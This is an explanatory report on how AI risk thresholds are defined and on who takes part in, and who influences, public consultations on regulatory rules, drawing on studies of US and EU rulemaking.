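# Who shapes public consultations on AI risk thresholds

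## What is an AI risk threshold, and how is the public consulted on one?

A threshold for advanced AI is a point, fixed in advance, above which a developer (a company that trains advanced AI models) must take further measures, such as testing the model more closely, adding safeguards, notifying a regulator or holding back the release. Developers began publishing their own thresholds in 2023, and officials in the EU and the United States soon wrote others into public rules. Since 2024, governments and international bodies have also asked outsiders where thresholds should be set. It matters who replies, whose replies change the threshold, and whose risk tolerance the final threshold reflects. Risk tolerance is the level of risk a person or group will accept given what they expect to gain.

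### Four kinds of threshold

A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of a harm. For example, under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) sketched a possible AI version, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They left X and Y blank, and at the time they knew of no developer with clear limits of this sort.

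A *capability threshold* describes what a model can do and usually the safeguards its developer then needs. OpenAI, for instance, set two levels, "High" and "Critical". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the definitions, under which a High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm and a Critical one presents a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route.

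A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of arithmetic. The best-known example is in the EU's AI Act. Under the current text of *Article 51*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model above the threshold is still legal, but its developer must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against cyberattack. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold, and must revise the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it obsolete.

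A *red line* marks a capability or behaviour that is unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. Chinese and Western scientists proposed several in March 2024, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces their list. One is that no system should be able to copy or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help.

The measures that are easiest to take are the least directly related to harm. A developer can forecast training compute before a run begins, but compute is only a rough guide to the model's capabilities. Capabilities are in turn only a rough guide to danger, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore want regulators to use compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safeguards, with risk thresholds as the basis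 for both. Someone would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then trace the paths from a capability to a harm, for example from laboratory instructions to a biological attack, and look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the agreed limit. That level would become the capability threshold.

Most developers have skipped the first step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers usually express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, without stating likelihood or severity. This omission is easy to miss because many people call any of the four kinds of threshold a "risk threshold". OpenAI used the phrase for its capability thresholds in 2023, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used it in 2024 for a consultation with questions about compute.

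### The fact and the value in a threshold

A risk threshold can be written as a rule: go ahead only if P ≤ P*. P is the probability that a model will contribute to a harm of a given size within a year, and P* is the highest probability that whoever sets the rule will accept. Evidence about the model can be used to estimate P but not to set P*, which depends on how people value what they stand to lose and gain.

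Existing safety rules show how widely P* can vary. Koessler and colleagues draw on a survey of thresholds for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK's Health and Safety Commission treated a yearly likelihood of one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment set the corresponding levels at one in a billion and one in 100 billion. If British and Swiss engineers agreed that a hazard had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 1,000 people, it would be acceptable under the British figures but 100,000 times the acceptable Swiss level. Some of that gap may come from differences in what the rules cover, since a limit on one narrow source of danger ought to be stricter than a limit on many together. Some may reflect the benefits of the activity,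 but deciding that a benefit justifies a higher chance of mass death is itself a value judgement.

Regulators have rarely derived such numbers from first principles. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have copied them from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators went further and calculated how much benefit aviation delivers for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure benefit, then applied that ratio to ships. This still assumed that aviation strikes the right balance between benefit and risk. For AI, revenue would also miss much of what people hope for, such as scientific discoveries that earn the developer nothing.

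Setting a risk threshold requires value judgments about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing risk further, and whether it is worse to stop a safe model or release a dangerous one. A virologist knows more than a bus driver about how a pathogen spreads, but has no better claim to decide how large a chance of an epidemic a country should accept for faster drug development. This is the basic case for consulting the public, though people need expert estimates of the risk to give a meaningful answer.

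Estimates of AI risk are poor because there are few past incidents to learn from, developers know most about what their models can do, and governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. The estimates also depend on value judgements. Developers often measure "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that they choose different baselines. If a developer counts rivals' models as part of the baseline, its own model adds little risk, and Koessler and colleagues warn that every developer could then excuse its recklessness by pointing to the others. The period covered also matters, since an estimate limited to twelve months leaves out a weapons programme that takes three years. These choices look technical, and a developer or regulator can make them without consulting anyone.

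The value judgement in a threshold is easiest to overlook when the threshold includes no probability. OpenAI describes severe harm as death or injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no numerical probability attached to any specific risk. OpenAI therefore decides how much of an increase counts as "significant". The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP also involves a trade-off between burdening developers of harmless models and missing a harmful one. According to the OECD web post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, specialists from AI, aviation and nuclear power agreed at a meeting that thresholds answer the question "how safe is safe enough?" They added that a precise-looking probability can conceal the judgement behind it.

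### From the Seoul summit to the consultations

Thresholds became a subject of international agreement at the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. On the first day, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company undertakes to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation, and to explain how it chose them (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents). It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. The commitments mention the public as a possible participant only once, where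 the companies agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders, including the public, help to assess their models and safety frameworks.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China took part in the talks but did not sign. The text, which the Australian government reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), commits the signatories to less than the companies had promised. They "plan to collaborate" with the private sector, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigation, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The statement does not list the general public among these partners. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe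 AI risks* that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on where risks become severe. Nobody at Seoul specified what should happen if the companies' thresholds differed from the countries'.

The OECD opened its online consultation that July, citing the Seoul agreements, and surveyed experts in the autumn. Other consultations had separate origins. The US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 under a 2023 executive order, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI grew out of the AI Act. On 7 February 2025, just before the French summit, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a session, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), whose first panel was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?" The governments at Seoul had wanted proposals by the French summit, but specialists were still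 debating whether thresholds were useful.

As of November 2026, Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, had still not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds for AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, put this first in its list of ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The committee wrote that the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and they observe that companies already make these decisions implicitly each time they release a model.

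### Forms of consultation

Officials use several procedures to gather views, and these give outsiders very different rights.

| Form | Who may speak | Who picks the questions | Must the authority answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | Anyone | The agency, by publishing a draft rule | Yes, it must consider comments and respond to significant ones |
| Request for information | Anyone | The agency | No comparable duty |
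| Open online consultation | Anyone who can use the website | The organiser | Not unless the organiser promises to or local law requires it |
| Multi-stakeholder drafting | Those the organiser admits | The organiser and the drafters | Depends on the rules of the process |
| Expert survey | Those the researchers invite | The researchers | No |

Notice and comment is the ordinary US procedure for making regulations, which Congress outlined in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency must consider and respond to important objections or risk losing the rule in court, but it may still reject what every commenter asked for. The public also comments on a draft whose main features officials have already chosen. The Commerce Department's proposal, published in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, gave the public until 11 October to comment on requiring quarterly reports from developers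 of powerful models. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the reporting threshold as 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order had already directed the department to require reports, so commenters could influence the details more than whether to require reports at all. They could also mark business information as confidential and file a redacted public version, so a developer could support its argument with evidence its critics couldn't check. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

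An agency issues a request for information before it proposes a rule. Respondents then have a better chance of changing officials' minds, but officials are harder to hold to account afterwards because the agency can collect the replies and do nothing further. An open online consultation works in much the same way. In its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the OECD put six questions to anyone who logged in, and said that the results would inform further research and products for policymakers and industry. The questions covered useful publications, compute, alternatives to compute, methods, requirements for systems that exceed a threshold, and any other considerations. None asked how much risk respondents would accept, so the consultation could not establish P*, although people could raise the matter under the last question.

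In multi-stakeholder drafting, the method used for the EU code, companies, civil society, academics and officials help write the text. A participant may see several drafts and argue over single words, so taking part requires staff time as well as an invitation. Expert surveys require far less work from each respondent. In the survey that Schuett and colleagues ran for the OECD and its partners, respondents rated their agreement with 98 prepared statements and could add comments. Such a survey can show where specialists agree on whether an evaluation method works. But when specialists say how cautious society should be, they are giving their own preferences, and a group of invited experts is a poor sample of the population.

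### Participation, influence and capture

Participation concerns who submits views. Influence concerns whose views change the outcome, and counting submissions does not measure it.

Suppose an agency proposes that developers report every model that takes more than 10^26 FLOP to train. It receives ten thousand comments, of which nine thousand are copies of a campaign group's letter asking for a stricter threshold of 10^25. A single developer sends a long technical comment arguing that computation used to generate synthetic training data should not count towards the total. The agency keeps the threshold at 10^26 but accepts the developer's method of counting, so the developer's one comment has more effect on the rule than the campaign's nine thousand.

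That alone does not amount to capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The developer may have been right that synthetic data adds little to a model's dangerous capabilities, in which case the agency has corrected a mistake and the public loses nothing. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the industry's efforts brought about the change and that it left the public less protected. The critic would also need some account of the public interest, which for a threshold includes how much risk the public is willing to bear. The new way of counting lets some larger models go unreported. If those models are dangerous, the agency has accepted more risk on everyone's behalf, although the comment that persuaded it was only about the counting method.

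## Who takes part when governments ask for comments on rules?

Researchers were counting comments on ordinary regulations long before anyone consulted the public about AI. They have studied rules on toxic air pollution, banking, food safety and clothes washers, among other subjects. Most found that businesses comment more than anyone else, especially the businesses a rule would bind, but how much more depends a good deal on what the researcher counts.

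Marissa Golden's early and much-cited *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) examined the comments on eleven proposed rules from three US agencies, which deal with the environment, road safety and housing. Businesses and their trade associations sent at least two-thirds of the comments on the environmental and road safety rules, and all of the comments on some of them. The housing rules drew a wider mix, including public bodies and advocacy groups. Eleven rules are too few for a national average, but *Rulemaking in the Shade*, a later study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, found a similar pattern in the US Environmental Protection Agency's standards for toxic air pollutants. Industry sent 81% of the comments, governments 7% and public interest groups 4%, according to a summary in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

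Rossi and Stack (2023) note that many US rulemakings attract no comments from individual citizens or from groups that represent the public, such as labour and consumer organisations. Having no such comments is a bigger problem than having a few, because an official needs only one good comment from a consumer group to weigh its objection against twenty comments from manufacturers.

### Wealth and the Dodd-Frank rules

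Counting all "business" comments together hides the difference between a global bank and a two-branch lender. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, compared richer organisations with poorer ones of the same kind. They collected all 264,709 public comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, leaving much of the detail to regulators. The comments concern 239 rulemakings by seven agencies between July 2010 and July 2018.

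No single register lists the wealth of every organisation, so the team combined several. For listed companies they used market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares. For banks and credit unions (customer-owned lenders) they used the assets reported to regulators, and for non-profits the assets and revenue on their tax filings. They added donations to political campaigns and declared spending on lobbying. The databases cover nearly 500,000 organisations. A program matched these to the names on the comments, and the researchers checked more than 30,000 comments by hand. The matched dataset has 5,869 organisations, which sent 52,672 comments, though the paper's abstract gives the number of organisations as over 6,000. Because the databases also list organisations that did not comment, the team could compare them with those that did, whereas most studies of participation cover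 only those that took part.

In every category the commenters were richer:

| Kind of organisation | Average assets of those that commented | Average assets of those that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Credit unions | $675 million | $183 million |
| Industry associations | $9 million | $2 million |
| Other non-profits | $98 million | $9 million |

Banks that commented had over three times the average assets of banks that did not. Among listed companies, the median commenter was worth about twice as much as the median non-commenter. This is probably a better guide to the typical gap, because a few very large banks can greatly raise an average. The team's statistical model suggests that as a listed company's value rises from one billion dollars to one trillion, its chance of commenting on any Dodd-Frank rule rises only from about 7% to about 14%.

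The profit motive also mattered. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 3% of savings associations (which mainly provide home loans), 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. Wealth does not fully explain the difference. Among banks with about a billion dollars in assets, the model's estimated chance of commenting is 29% for a commercial bank and 12% for a savings association.

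Carpenter and colleagues then asked whose comments shaped the final rule. They looked for runs of at least ten words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule but not in the draft, and counted the words in those runs. Among banks and other companies, richer commenters had more matching words. The pattern was less clear for non-profits. Richer organisations also wrote more technical comments, which the team measured by counting legal citations and terms from a dictionary of finance. Each extra legal citation was associated with about 14 more matching words, and every ten extra technical terms with about one more.

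Among listed companies, this sophistication accounted for much of the link between wealth and matching text, while campaign donations and lobbying spending accounted for very little. Money seems to have helped at this stage by paying for lawyers and analysts. The researchers also tested whether rich organisations succeed because they speak for more people. Using volunteers as a measure of membership, they found that non-profits with more volunteers were no more likely to comment or to see their words in the rule.

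Matching words are an imperfect sign of influence. The count includes the preamble to the final rule, where an agency discusses the comments it rejected as well as those it accepted. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the commenter and the agency may both have copied a third document. A long comment also has more phrases to match and more room for jargon, which could produce some of the correlation. As a check, the team read the highest-scoring comments and found real changes. The top-scoring comment, which a law firm submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce and others, included a 19-page letter and a marked-up copy of the draft rule, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted several of its edits. But an advocacy group, Occupy the SEC, also scored near the top. It had asked the SEC to apply a trading restriction to banks' leading employees as well as to the banks, and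 the SEC did. Steven Rashin, one of the co-authors, had earlier studied thousands of comments on SEC rules and found no correlation between a commenter's resources and its success. The evidence that wealth affects who comments is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects the text of the rules.

### Consultations in the European Union

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, invites online comments from anyone. Commenting online costs far less than a trip to Brussels, and the Commission has promoted these consultations partly to hear from consumer groups, trade unions and environmental organisations. Businesses still outnumber these groups. *Who feeds information to regulators?* (Beyers and Arras, 2019) puts the usual share of citizen groups and other non-business interests at between 10 and 30%, based on *Determinants of Upper-Class Dominance in the Heavenly Chorus*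 (Rasmussen and Carroll, 2013) and several other articles.

Beyers and Arras found a much lower share in consultations by the EU's specialised agencies, which advise on rules and fill in their technical details. They coded 358 consultations that ten agencies held in 2013 and 2014. Businesses in the regulated industry made up 57.7% of the participants and other businesses 14.3%. Public authorities accounted for 12.3%, experts such as professional bodies and research institutes for 10.7%, and non-business interests for 5%. In 70% of the consultations, no consumer group, union, environmental group or similar organisation took part, while the regulated industry was absent from only 7%.

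These averages combine subjects that differ widely. In banking, 86% of participants came from the regulated industry and under 2% from non-business groups, while in food safety the figures were 29% and 11%. Beyers and Arras suggest that access to information may explain some of the difference. Banks hold nearly all the data about the risks on their own books, whereas a consumer organisation or a university can test food for itself. Advanced AI probably falls between the two, since outsiders can test a model once it is on sale but depend on the developer for most information about it before then.

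Individual citizens are hardly more visible in the Commission's own consultations. In *'Have Your Say' in practice*, Neumann, Lang and Meng (2025) sampled nearly 400 that closed between 2014 and 2021. They found that citizens participated little and inconsistently, even in policy areas that people generally care about, and that companies had a substantial lead. But only about 200 of these consultations had usable response figures, so the evidence is incomplete.

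### The problem of what to count

An American study of climate and energy rules seems to contradict all of this. Holm and Goodwin found that individuals sent 98% of the comments, a figure they repeat in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (2025). The Center for Progressive Reform, the advocacy organisation where both work, puts the sample at more than 52,000 comments on five rules. Organisations of every kind therefore sent only about a thousand comments, and businesses sent at most 2% of the total.

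For the 2025 article, Holm and Goodwin analysed the text of 88,925 comments on five proposals. Two came from the Department of Energy and set efficiency standards for furnaces and clothes washers. Two came from the federal energy regulator, on planning power lines and on the climate effects of gas projects, and the last, from the Department of Transportation, concerned emissions from highway traffic. Most individuals sent form letters based on fewer than ten templates. Organisations sent the long, technical comments, such as a 43-page submission from two gas industry associations, and large environmental groups also wrote at length. Holm and Goodwin count both the Sierra Club and the American Gas Association among the "repeat players" with the staff to cover many issues at once. Industry and environmental groups alike put as many arguments on the record as they can, with a later lawsuit in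 mind. The five proposals are a small sample that Holm and Goodwin chose for variety, and energy has unusually strong campaign groups on both sides.

On the same five rules, industry accounts for a tiny minority of all comments, but it is one of the two large groups among organisations that commented and a major presence among the long technical submissions. Carpenter and colleagues, by contrast, excluded individuals, because most send form letters and the organisations behind those letters usually file technical comments of their own. That is reasonable in a study of lobbying by organisations, but the 52,672 comments in their matched dataset are only a fifth of all the comments they collected.

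Several less obvious decisions also affect the figures, including how to treat anonymous comments. When the GW Regulatory Studies Center analysed submissions to three US agencies about their existing rules, a substantial portion were anonymous. Among the commenters it could identify, organisations outnumbered individuals, and business groups were the main type of organisation. Researchers who exclude anonymous comments may well be excluding mostly private citizens.

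Another question is whether to count a participant once or every time it appears. Beyers and Arras identified 2,677 separate participants, who made 6,442 appearances in total. Of these participants, 115 (about 4%) took part in ten or more consultations, so they made at least 18% of all appearances. The 57.7% share for regulated business is a share of appearances, so it gives more weight to organisations that reply repeatedly.

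A researcher can also measure what share of businesses comment, rather than what share of comments come from businesses. Carpenter and colleagues found that 12% of commercial banks and 0.2% of ordinary non-profits commented. We can learn little from these rates about who fills the docket, the official file of comments on a rule. If there were 5,000 commercial banks and 400,000 non-profits, 600 banks and 800 non-profits would comment at those rates.

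Businesses can want different things from a rule, so a tally that groups all their comments together can hide disagreement. In the EU's consultations on chemicals, companies that make chemicals were 33% of participants, and companies in other sectors, such as carmakers that use them, were 46%. Banks split in a similar way over Dodd-Frank, which limited the fees that large banks could charge on debit card payments and exempted banks with under $10 billion in assets. Small banks worried that the limit would become the market norm, and their association asked the Federal Reserve to make the card networks keep two separate fee schedules. The Federal Reserve declined.

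### Why the firm writes and the public does not

The economist Mancur Olson set out the usual explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which an example with invented figures can illustrate. Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost one firm 10 million, but without it 10 million people would each lose protection worth 5 to them. The public's total stake is 50 million, five times the firm's. A professional comment costs 20,000 and raises the chance that the regulator decides the commenter's way by one percentage point.

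One percentage point of 10 million is worth 100,000 to the firm, so it gains 80,000 after paying 20,000 for the comment. A comment on the other side would be worth 500,000 to the public but only 0.05 to any one person, so nobody would spend 20,000 to write it. Even if a single comment were certain to save the rule, its author would gain only 5.

The people affected could split the cost, which comes to 0.002 each. But those who didn't pay would get the same protection as those who did, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Someone would also have to find and persuade the contributors, which would cost far more than 20,000. The firm has neither problem, and its comment is often cheaper to write because it already knows its own costs and products.

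Firms can face a milder version of the same problem when a rule affects hundreds of them. Trade associations largely solve it by collecting dues in advance, and a very large firm may have so much at stake that it pays for a comment alone. This makes the Dodd-Frank findings harder to interpret, because a rich bank can better afford a lawyer but also stands to lose more from a strict rule. A simple link between assets and commenting cannot separate the effect of wealth from the effect of having more at stake. The difference matters for reform because free legal help would bring in groups that care but cannot pay, but would do little for people who each have too little at stake to spend an afternoon on a comment.

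Beyers and Arras provide some evidence that difficult language is not the main barrier for consumer and environmental groups. Their model predicts that these groups make up 2% of participants when the agency's announcement is highly complex and 7% when it is very simple. Timing had a similar effect, with the groups making up 9% at the early stage of general policy advice and 3% once an agency was working out how to apply an existing law. Beyers and Arras describe both differences as small. In 2010, members of the European Parliament tried a more direct remedy by calling for a new organisation, Finance Watch, to develop expertise that could counter the financial industry's.

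AI thresholds fit Olson's account closely. A few developers would pay for extra tests or a delayed release, and they can estimate the cost. Everyone would benefit from the lower risk, but hardly anyone could estimate by how much. The benefits of a faster release are just as thinly spread, so the missing comments would not all have called for more caution. A patient who would accept a somewhat higher risk for quicker medical research has no more reason to pay for a professional comment than a neighbour who wants the strictest limit. Developers may argue for the patient's position because it suits them, but they argue for whatever level of risk is best for their business.

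### When the public does write

In the summer of 2018 the European Commission asked whether the EU should stop changing its clocks twice a year. It received 4.6 million responses in about six weeks, the most for any of its consultations, according to the European Court of Auditors. People across Europe knew the subject from experience and could answer without legal help. The Parliament Magazine's *Is the EU's consultation process broken?* (2023) says the Commission's feedback website normally receives about 80 submissions per consultation. It contrasts this with the 120,000 citizens who responded on a proposed law on companies' responsibility for abuses in their supply chains, after civil society groups ran a four-month campaign and built their own website for the purpose.

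Salient subjects, those that many people notice and care about, can therefore reverse the usual proportions. Røed and Hansen found that participation in EU online consultations depends on both the salience and the complexity of the issue. Few consultations are salient. Beyers and Arras looked for public attention to the 20 agency consultations with the most participants and found little or none. Neumann and colleagues found low turnout even in popular policy areas, which suggests that an interesting subject is not always enough.

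Usually someone has to organise the response. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord shows in *Public Pressure* that most public comments in US federal rulemaking are part of organised campaigns. A campaign gets round Olson's problem by reducing the effort of commenting. A group drafts one letter, and a supporter can add a name in a minute or two, which may be worthwhile even for someone with a stake of 5. But the group decides what the letter asks for, so someone who wants a slightly weaker rule, or a much stronger one, has to write a separate letter or sign one that only roughly matches their view.

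Even a huge response comes only from people who chose to reply. The 4.6 million people who wrote about clock changes were less than 1% of the EU's residents, and people who disliked the practice had more reason to write than people who had never thought about it. On the American energy rules, individuals wrote overwhelmingly about climate change, and organisations made most of the detailed arguments about how the rules should work.

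## How much do comments change final rules, and whose comments?

Agencies change their rules after reading comments, but mostly in the details, and they reject more requests than they accept. Researchers disagree about whether businesses get the changes they ask for more often than other commenters do. They have studied different kinds of rules, and it is hard to show that a comment caused a change.

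### How researchers measure influence

A typical study compares what commenters asked for with how the rule changed between draft and final versions. Suppose a draft rule gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious incident. A trade association asks for 30 days and a safety group asks for three. The researcher codes the first comment as a request for a looser rule and the second as a request for a stricter one. If the final rule allows 30 days, she records a change in the looser direction. After doing this for hundreds of comments, she can test whether final rules move towards one group's requests more often than towards another's.

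The trade association got what it asked for, but its comment may not be the reason. The agency's lawyers may have noticed that 15 days conflicted with another law, or a senator may have called the agency. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord distinguishes lobbying success (getting the desired result) from influence (causing it). Researchers can observe success but have to infer influence, because they can't rerun the rulemaking without the comment.

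The answer also depends on how finely researchers divide up a rule. *When Will They Listen?* (Shapiro, 2013) examined 12 rules for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. All 12 changed between the draft and the final version, so asking only whether a rule changed would have shown almost nothing. *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (Leahey) argues that researchers should track each instruction about what a company must, must not or may do, and finds that about a third of these survive. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) matched drafts to final rules in nearly 7,000 rulemakings and found that 57% of provisions survive.

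Definitions may explain much of that gap. If an agency rewords a sentence and moves it, a computer program may record one obligation as deleted and another as new. Fan and Yao (2026) ran into this problem in *Who Gets Heeded?* with rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which often renumbers its sections. Their program classed 61.8% of obligations as modified when it searched for each one only in its original section, but 27.4% when it searched the whole final rule.

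### Business comments on low-profile rules

The best-known evidence of a business advantage is Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which analysed more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business comments had an important influence on the content of final rules and that comments from other groups did not. Business had more influence on rules where it submitted a larger share of the comments.

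Earlier researchers had found less influence of any kind. Marissa Golden's 1998 study showed that businesses sent most of the comments, but she concluded that a commenter's identity made no difference to whether the agency changed its rule. Agencies were unlikely to change a rule, and tended to do so when commenters agreed that a change was needed. In 2004, William West found significant changes in only 16 of the 42 rules he studied, and could not tell whether comments had caused them. Golden and West had relied on interviews with officials and on the preambles to final rules. Yackee and Yackee worked from the comments themselves, which let them look for patterns that officials might not notice or admit.

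It is not clear why a larger share of comments from businesses should bring them more influence. Many similar comments may persuade officials that a problem is real, or that a whole industry is ready to sue. Businesses may also succeed because nobody submitted opposing comments. According to Shapiro's review of the literature, Amy McKay and Susan Yackee used the same data to study rules that drew comments on both sides, and found that the side with more substantive comments was more likely to gain changes. A lone consumer group facing twenty manufacturers may therefore do badly even if officials are not biased against consumer groups.

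These results come from rules that few people noticed, and Susan Yackee cautioned that they might not apply to more political rules. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), she studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that the groups had less influence where Congress was paying attention. The president's attention had no such effect. An AI threshold would probably interest Congress more than most of the rules in these studies did, so business comments might count for less. The finding that other groups had no influence may also be wrong, because a statistical test can easily miss a real effect when a group sends few comments.

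### Rules with more money at stake

Shapiro chose rules with an economic impact of at least $100 million a year. They came from seven agencies, covered topics such as construction cranes, cigarette warnings and refrigerators, and received an average of 1,126 comments each. His two assistants read the preambles and listed every issue the agency said commenters had raised, 708 in all. For each issue, they recorded what the commenters wanted and how the agency replied. Agencies agreed with commenters on 42% of the issues and changed the rule in about 90% of those cases.

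| What the commenters wanted | Issues with a clear agency response | Agency agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter regulation | 268 | 35% |
| Looser regulation | 202 | 41% |
| Clarification | 149 | 54% |

Agencies were more willing to clarify confusing language than to change policy. The difference in how often they accepted requests for stricter and looser rules was small enough to be chance. They accepted more requests to tighten a rule (95) than to loosen one (83) because commenters asked for stricter rules more often.

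This doesn't look like a bias towards business, but Shapiro measured something different from Yackee and Yackee. He tested what commenters wanted, not who they were, and a firm may well want a stricter rule for its competitors. He also gave every issue the same weight, so if an agency accepted ten small requests from environmental groups and one from industry that removed most of the rule's effect, the environmental groups would appear to have won. He relied on the agencies' own summaries of the comments, and he left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each because coding them would have taken too long.

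Issues raised by several people got longer replies than issues raised by one person, an average of 341 words compared with 154, but were no more likely to lead to a change. Commenters who said that the agency had no legal authority for its rule were the least successful. Agencies agreed with them 14% of the time and used an average of 552 words to explain why they disagreed, compared with 207 on other issues. Shapiro suspects that both sides were preparing for court. He also notes that an agency persuaded by such an argument would withdraw the rule, so his study of final rules would miss it.

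### Replies that change nothing

Courts expect agencies to respond to significant comments, so a reply may show only that officials are obeying the law. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026). *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Using citations to measure influence would therefore overrate well-resourced groups, since agencies may have rejected the comments they cited.

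The largest dataset, from Spangher and colleagues, covers 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used language models to connect comments to the agencies' replies and to changes in the rules' text. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Most of the others received an acknowledgement or an unclear answer.

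The team also looked for commenters' wording in the final rules. When a comment matched a provision that the agency modified, its wording went directly into the rule about 11% of the time. For provisions that the agency added after the draft, the figure was 26%. In a similar share of cases, the agency took up the point in its own words. These rates leave out comments on provisions the agency didn't change, so they don't give the odds for an ordinary comment. Only about 18% of all comments could be linked to any reply. Language models judged whether wording had been copied, and when people checked 70 of those judgements, they confirmed 80%.

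### Changes that nobody asked for

Agencies also revise their drafts for reasons of their own, and Fan and Yao tried to find out how often. They studied 36 EPA rulemakings, most of which had attracted a lot of attention, with 70,075 analysable comments. In 29 of the rulemakings, they identified 12,243 proposed obligations and used a language model to judge which comments addressed which obligations. The EPA revised 69.0% of the 168 obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest.

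That gap of 17.5 percentage points may reflect the influence of comments, or it may only mean that controversial rules change more from start to finish. To check, Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were still about 1.5 times as high for the much-discussed obligations, but the plausible range ran from 0.83 to 2.87, which includes 1, the value for no association. The data are therefore consistent with both no effect and a large one.

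Commenters addressed only 684 of the obligations (5.6%), but the EPA revised about 6,300, so at least 5,600 of those it revised had no matching comment. Fan and Yao suggest that most redrafting results from second thoughts inside the agency, legal deadlines, the threat of lawsuits and White House review. They probably missed some influential comments, though, because more than half of EPA comments consist only of an attached file, and the sample includes just 1,634 of these. Many organisations comment this way, and one long industry submission could have addressed dozens of the obligations that seemed to have no comment.

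Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made little difference to how often the EPA revised it. The agency revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter. Fan and Yao take this as evidence that officials don't simply follow the weight of opinion. The evidence is weak, because some obligations had both supporters and opponents, and the measure records only whether the text changed, not in whose favour.

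Fan and Yao also found that obligations discussed mainly by organisations were more likely to get a light edit than a change of substance. If it held up, this finding would count against the view that organisations dominate the outcome. But only 15 light edits remained after two human readers corrected the program's labels. Fan and Yao also had to guess from comment titles which comments came from organisations. Under a stricter way of guessing, organisations were the majority of commenters on only four obligations, which is too few to test the finding.

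### What small investors can stop

At the SEC, the US financial regulator, the public seems to block proposals more successfully than it shapes them. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker, in *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, used a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules proposed between 1995 and 2024. They matched each answer in the letters to the specific question the SEC had asked in its proposal, which gave them about 395,000 positions to compare with the draft and the SEC's final action. They sorted the commenters into firms, experts, sophisticated investors such as hedge funds, and retail investors, who are individuals investing their own savings.

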